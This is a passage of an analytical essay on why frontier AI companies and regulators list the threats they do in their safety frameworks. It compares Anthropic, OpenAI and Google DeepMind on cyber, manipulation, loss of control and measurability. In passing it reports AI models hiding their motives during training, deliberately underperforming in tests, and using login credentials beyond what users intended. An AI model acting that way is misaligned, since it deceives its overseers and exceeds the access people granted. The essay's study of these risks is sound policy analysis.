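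Anthropic is the more informative case because its policy started without a cyber entry. In June 2026, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. It concluded that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations, and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. The policy that took effect in July still had no cyber entry, and the core threat models in the company's August risk report didn't include one either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, calls this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

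Evidence about misalignment also changed a risk rating but not the list of threats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned systems, from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Categories have changed at other times. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive unaided would prompt further testing instead of triggering stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level first considered, justified those safeguards. It added automated AI research in the same revision. OpenAI dropped persuasion when it adopted its five criteria. The international report covered 13 risks in 2025 but eight in 2026, after narrowing its scope to emerging risks. It lost sections on copyright, privacy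 and the environment, although nobody had shown that those harms weren't real.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The company added harmful manipulation in September 2025. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) also described a risk assessment process that identifies risks systematically. That process may have identified manipulation as a threat, but the company doesn't say so, and the EU code had listed manipulation two months earlier.

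In these cases, new findings mostly changed risk levels and safeguards, while categories changed along with criteria, scope or judgement. This counts against the simplest version of the evidence explanation, but the cases are few, and a good list shouldn't change often. If the original categories were broad and sensible, most new evidence would fit one of them.

### What companies can test

Ease of measurement affects which capabilities OpenAI's framework tracks, because OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it can be measured. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It didn't claim that the danger had fallen. The research list, rather than the three tracked categories, also contains several capabilities relevant to loss of control, including long-range autonomy,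 undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests.

Anthropic makes a similar choice within one category. Its threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now it assesses only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". AI research also probably suits the strengths of current systems, so convenience isn't the only reason.

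Other entries fit this explanation less well. Google DeepMind includes manipulation, though it acknowledges that research on manipulation's severe risks is at an early stage. The EU code also includes manipulation and loss of control, which are both harder to test than a model's ability to answer questions about laboratory work. Threats have also stayed on lists after their tests stopped working well. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, but the company kept the category.

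Ease of measurement therefore seems to be a better explanation of how much attention a threat gets than of whether it appears at all. The exception is a threat that nobody knows how to test a model for, such as gradual loss of influence. Such a threat may never be given a threshold.

### Borrowing in every direction

The companies are fairly open about borrowing from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google DeepMind cites both rivals as well as METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic says it wanted its policy to be an example that could inspire others.

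Regulators also drew on company frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU AI Act. When the EU code and a company framework agree, they are therefore not two independent judgements. The rules may now shape the frameworks as well, since companies have to write documents that satisfy them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) selects chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control because leading companies typically test for them. Its selection is therefore not independent support for the companies' choices.

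Chin also shows one way to avoid this problem. He describes risks by seven features, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from one agent or many, and whether its causes are linear or feed back on one another. One feature has three possible values and the other six have two each, which allows 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations. Chin doesn't work through them all, but he adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk partly because each has a distinct combination. The biological and chemical threats are intentional and linear, so a list that copied only threats of that kind would miss many of the other combinations.

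Agreement on a sensible item is weak evidence of copying, because people can choose the same item independently. Shared arbitrary details would be stronger evidence, and the structure of the frameworks offers some. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies and finds that all of them have provisions for accountability and for updating the policy, and eight have conditions for halting development. These features show that a common format has spread, but a company can borrow a format and still choose its own threats.

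Copying also doesn't easily explain why the lists differ. Anthropic has known for years that its competitors track cyberattacks, but still doesn't include them in its own list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, and Google DeepMind later added manipulation. Copying can't explain where the first list came from either. It is probably most useful for explaining why threats missing from early lists are still missing, because each new author starts with the existing headings.

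### One company with three lists

Anthropic provides the best evidence that a list's purpose affects which threats it includes. In a proposed legal framework for AI developers, Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three. Its own policy covers most of these threats but has no entry for cyber operations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) groups the misuse it found into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another.

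Biological misuse is the only danger on all three lists. The same company produced them from much the same knowledge, so they must differ mainly because they have different purposes. A law has to cover developers with different products and weaker defences. A misuse report covers the misuse that investigators caught. Anthropic intends its policy to cover only the worst catastrophes, and says a few well-studied threats will lead to better safeguards than a long list.

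The company also says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. Someone who wants to know which threats a company recognises therefore has to read more than its safety framework.

Laws can remove threats from a list as well as add them. California's act defines catastrophic risk partly by deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. This makes it easier to tell when a company has broken the rules, but it excludes harm that builds up over ten years through many small decisions.

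Commercial motives are harder to establish. A company protecting its sales would probably avoid listing harms that come from customers using its products as intended, because the remedy might be to sell less. Gradual loss of influence and mass unemployment are such harms, and no company has an entry for either. But their absence also fits the preference for measurable threats, and Anthropic does study AI's effects on jobs, though outside its policy. Commercial motives also don't easily explain why all three companies list automated AI research as a danger, since it is central to their plans.

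Commercial considerations are easier to see in the safeguards. Google DeepMind repeatedly weighs stronger security against "costs to innovation". Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a company that paused by itself might leave the lead to less careful rivals. These choices affect how companies respond to a threat once it is listed.

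### The case for evidence

The best argument that the lists reflect real dangers is that very different methods identify the same ones. The British government's morphological tables, the Ottawa workshop and expert surveys all include misuse and loss of control, and Carlsmith's and SaferAI's probability models each cover one of the two. If method were the main influence, the central threats would probably differ more from one method to another.

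Tests have since found some of the predicted behaviour, and a threat model deserves more credit for predicting a behaviour than for describing one already seen. People worried about AI systems deceiving their developers long before any system could do it, and researchers have now observed models that hide their motives during training. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 very occasionally used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. The banned accounts and the assessment of Astra are similar evidence for the cyber threat.

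This argument rules out the idea that misuse and loss of control are merely products of method, but it has limits. The people who used these methods had often read the same work and sometimes advised one another. The tests also support the early steps of a threat model, such as misusing a password, more than the later ones, such as taking over a power grid. Anthropic had found no incident that suggested a model was trying to achieve a seriously misaligned goal.

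Companies also find more evidence about the threats they look for. Anthropic monitors its coding agents and deliberately builds models with suspected faults to study them. Nobody puts comparable effort into measuring gradual loss of influence, so the lack of findings is only weak evidence against it. Evidence explains why the lists include weapons and loss of control much better than why they omit gradual loss of influence.

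Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A government department could record how often its staff overrule an AI system's recommendations, and occasionally plant a bad recommendation to see whether they notice. If staff overruled the system less often over time, it might simply have improved. But if they also stopped catching the planted errors, the department would have reason to worry, whether or not anyone had listed the threat.
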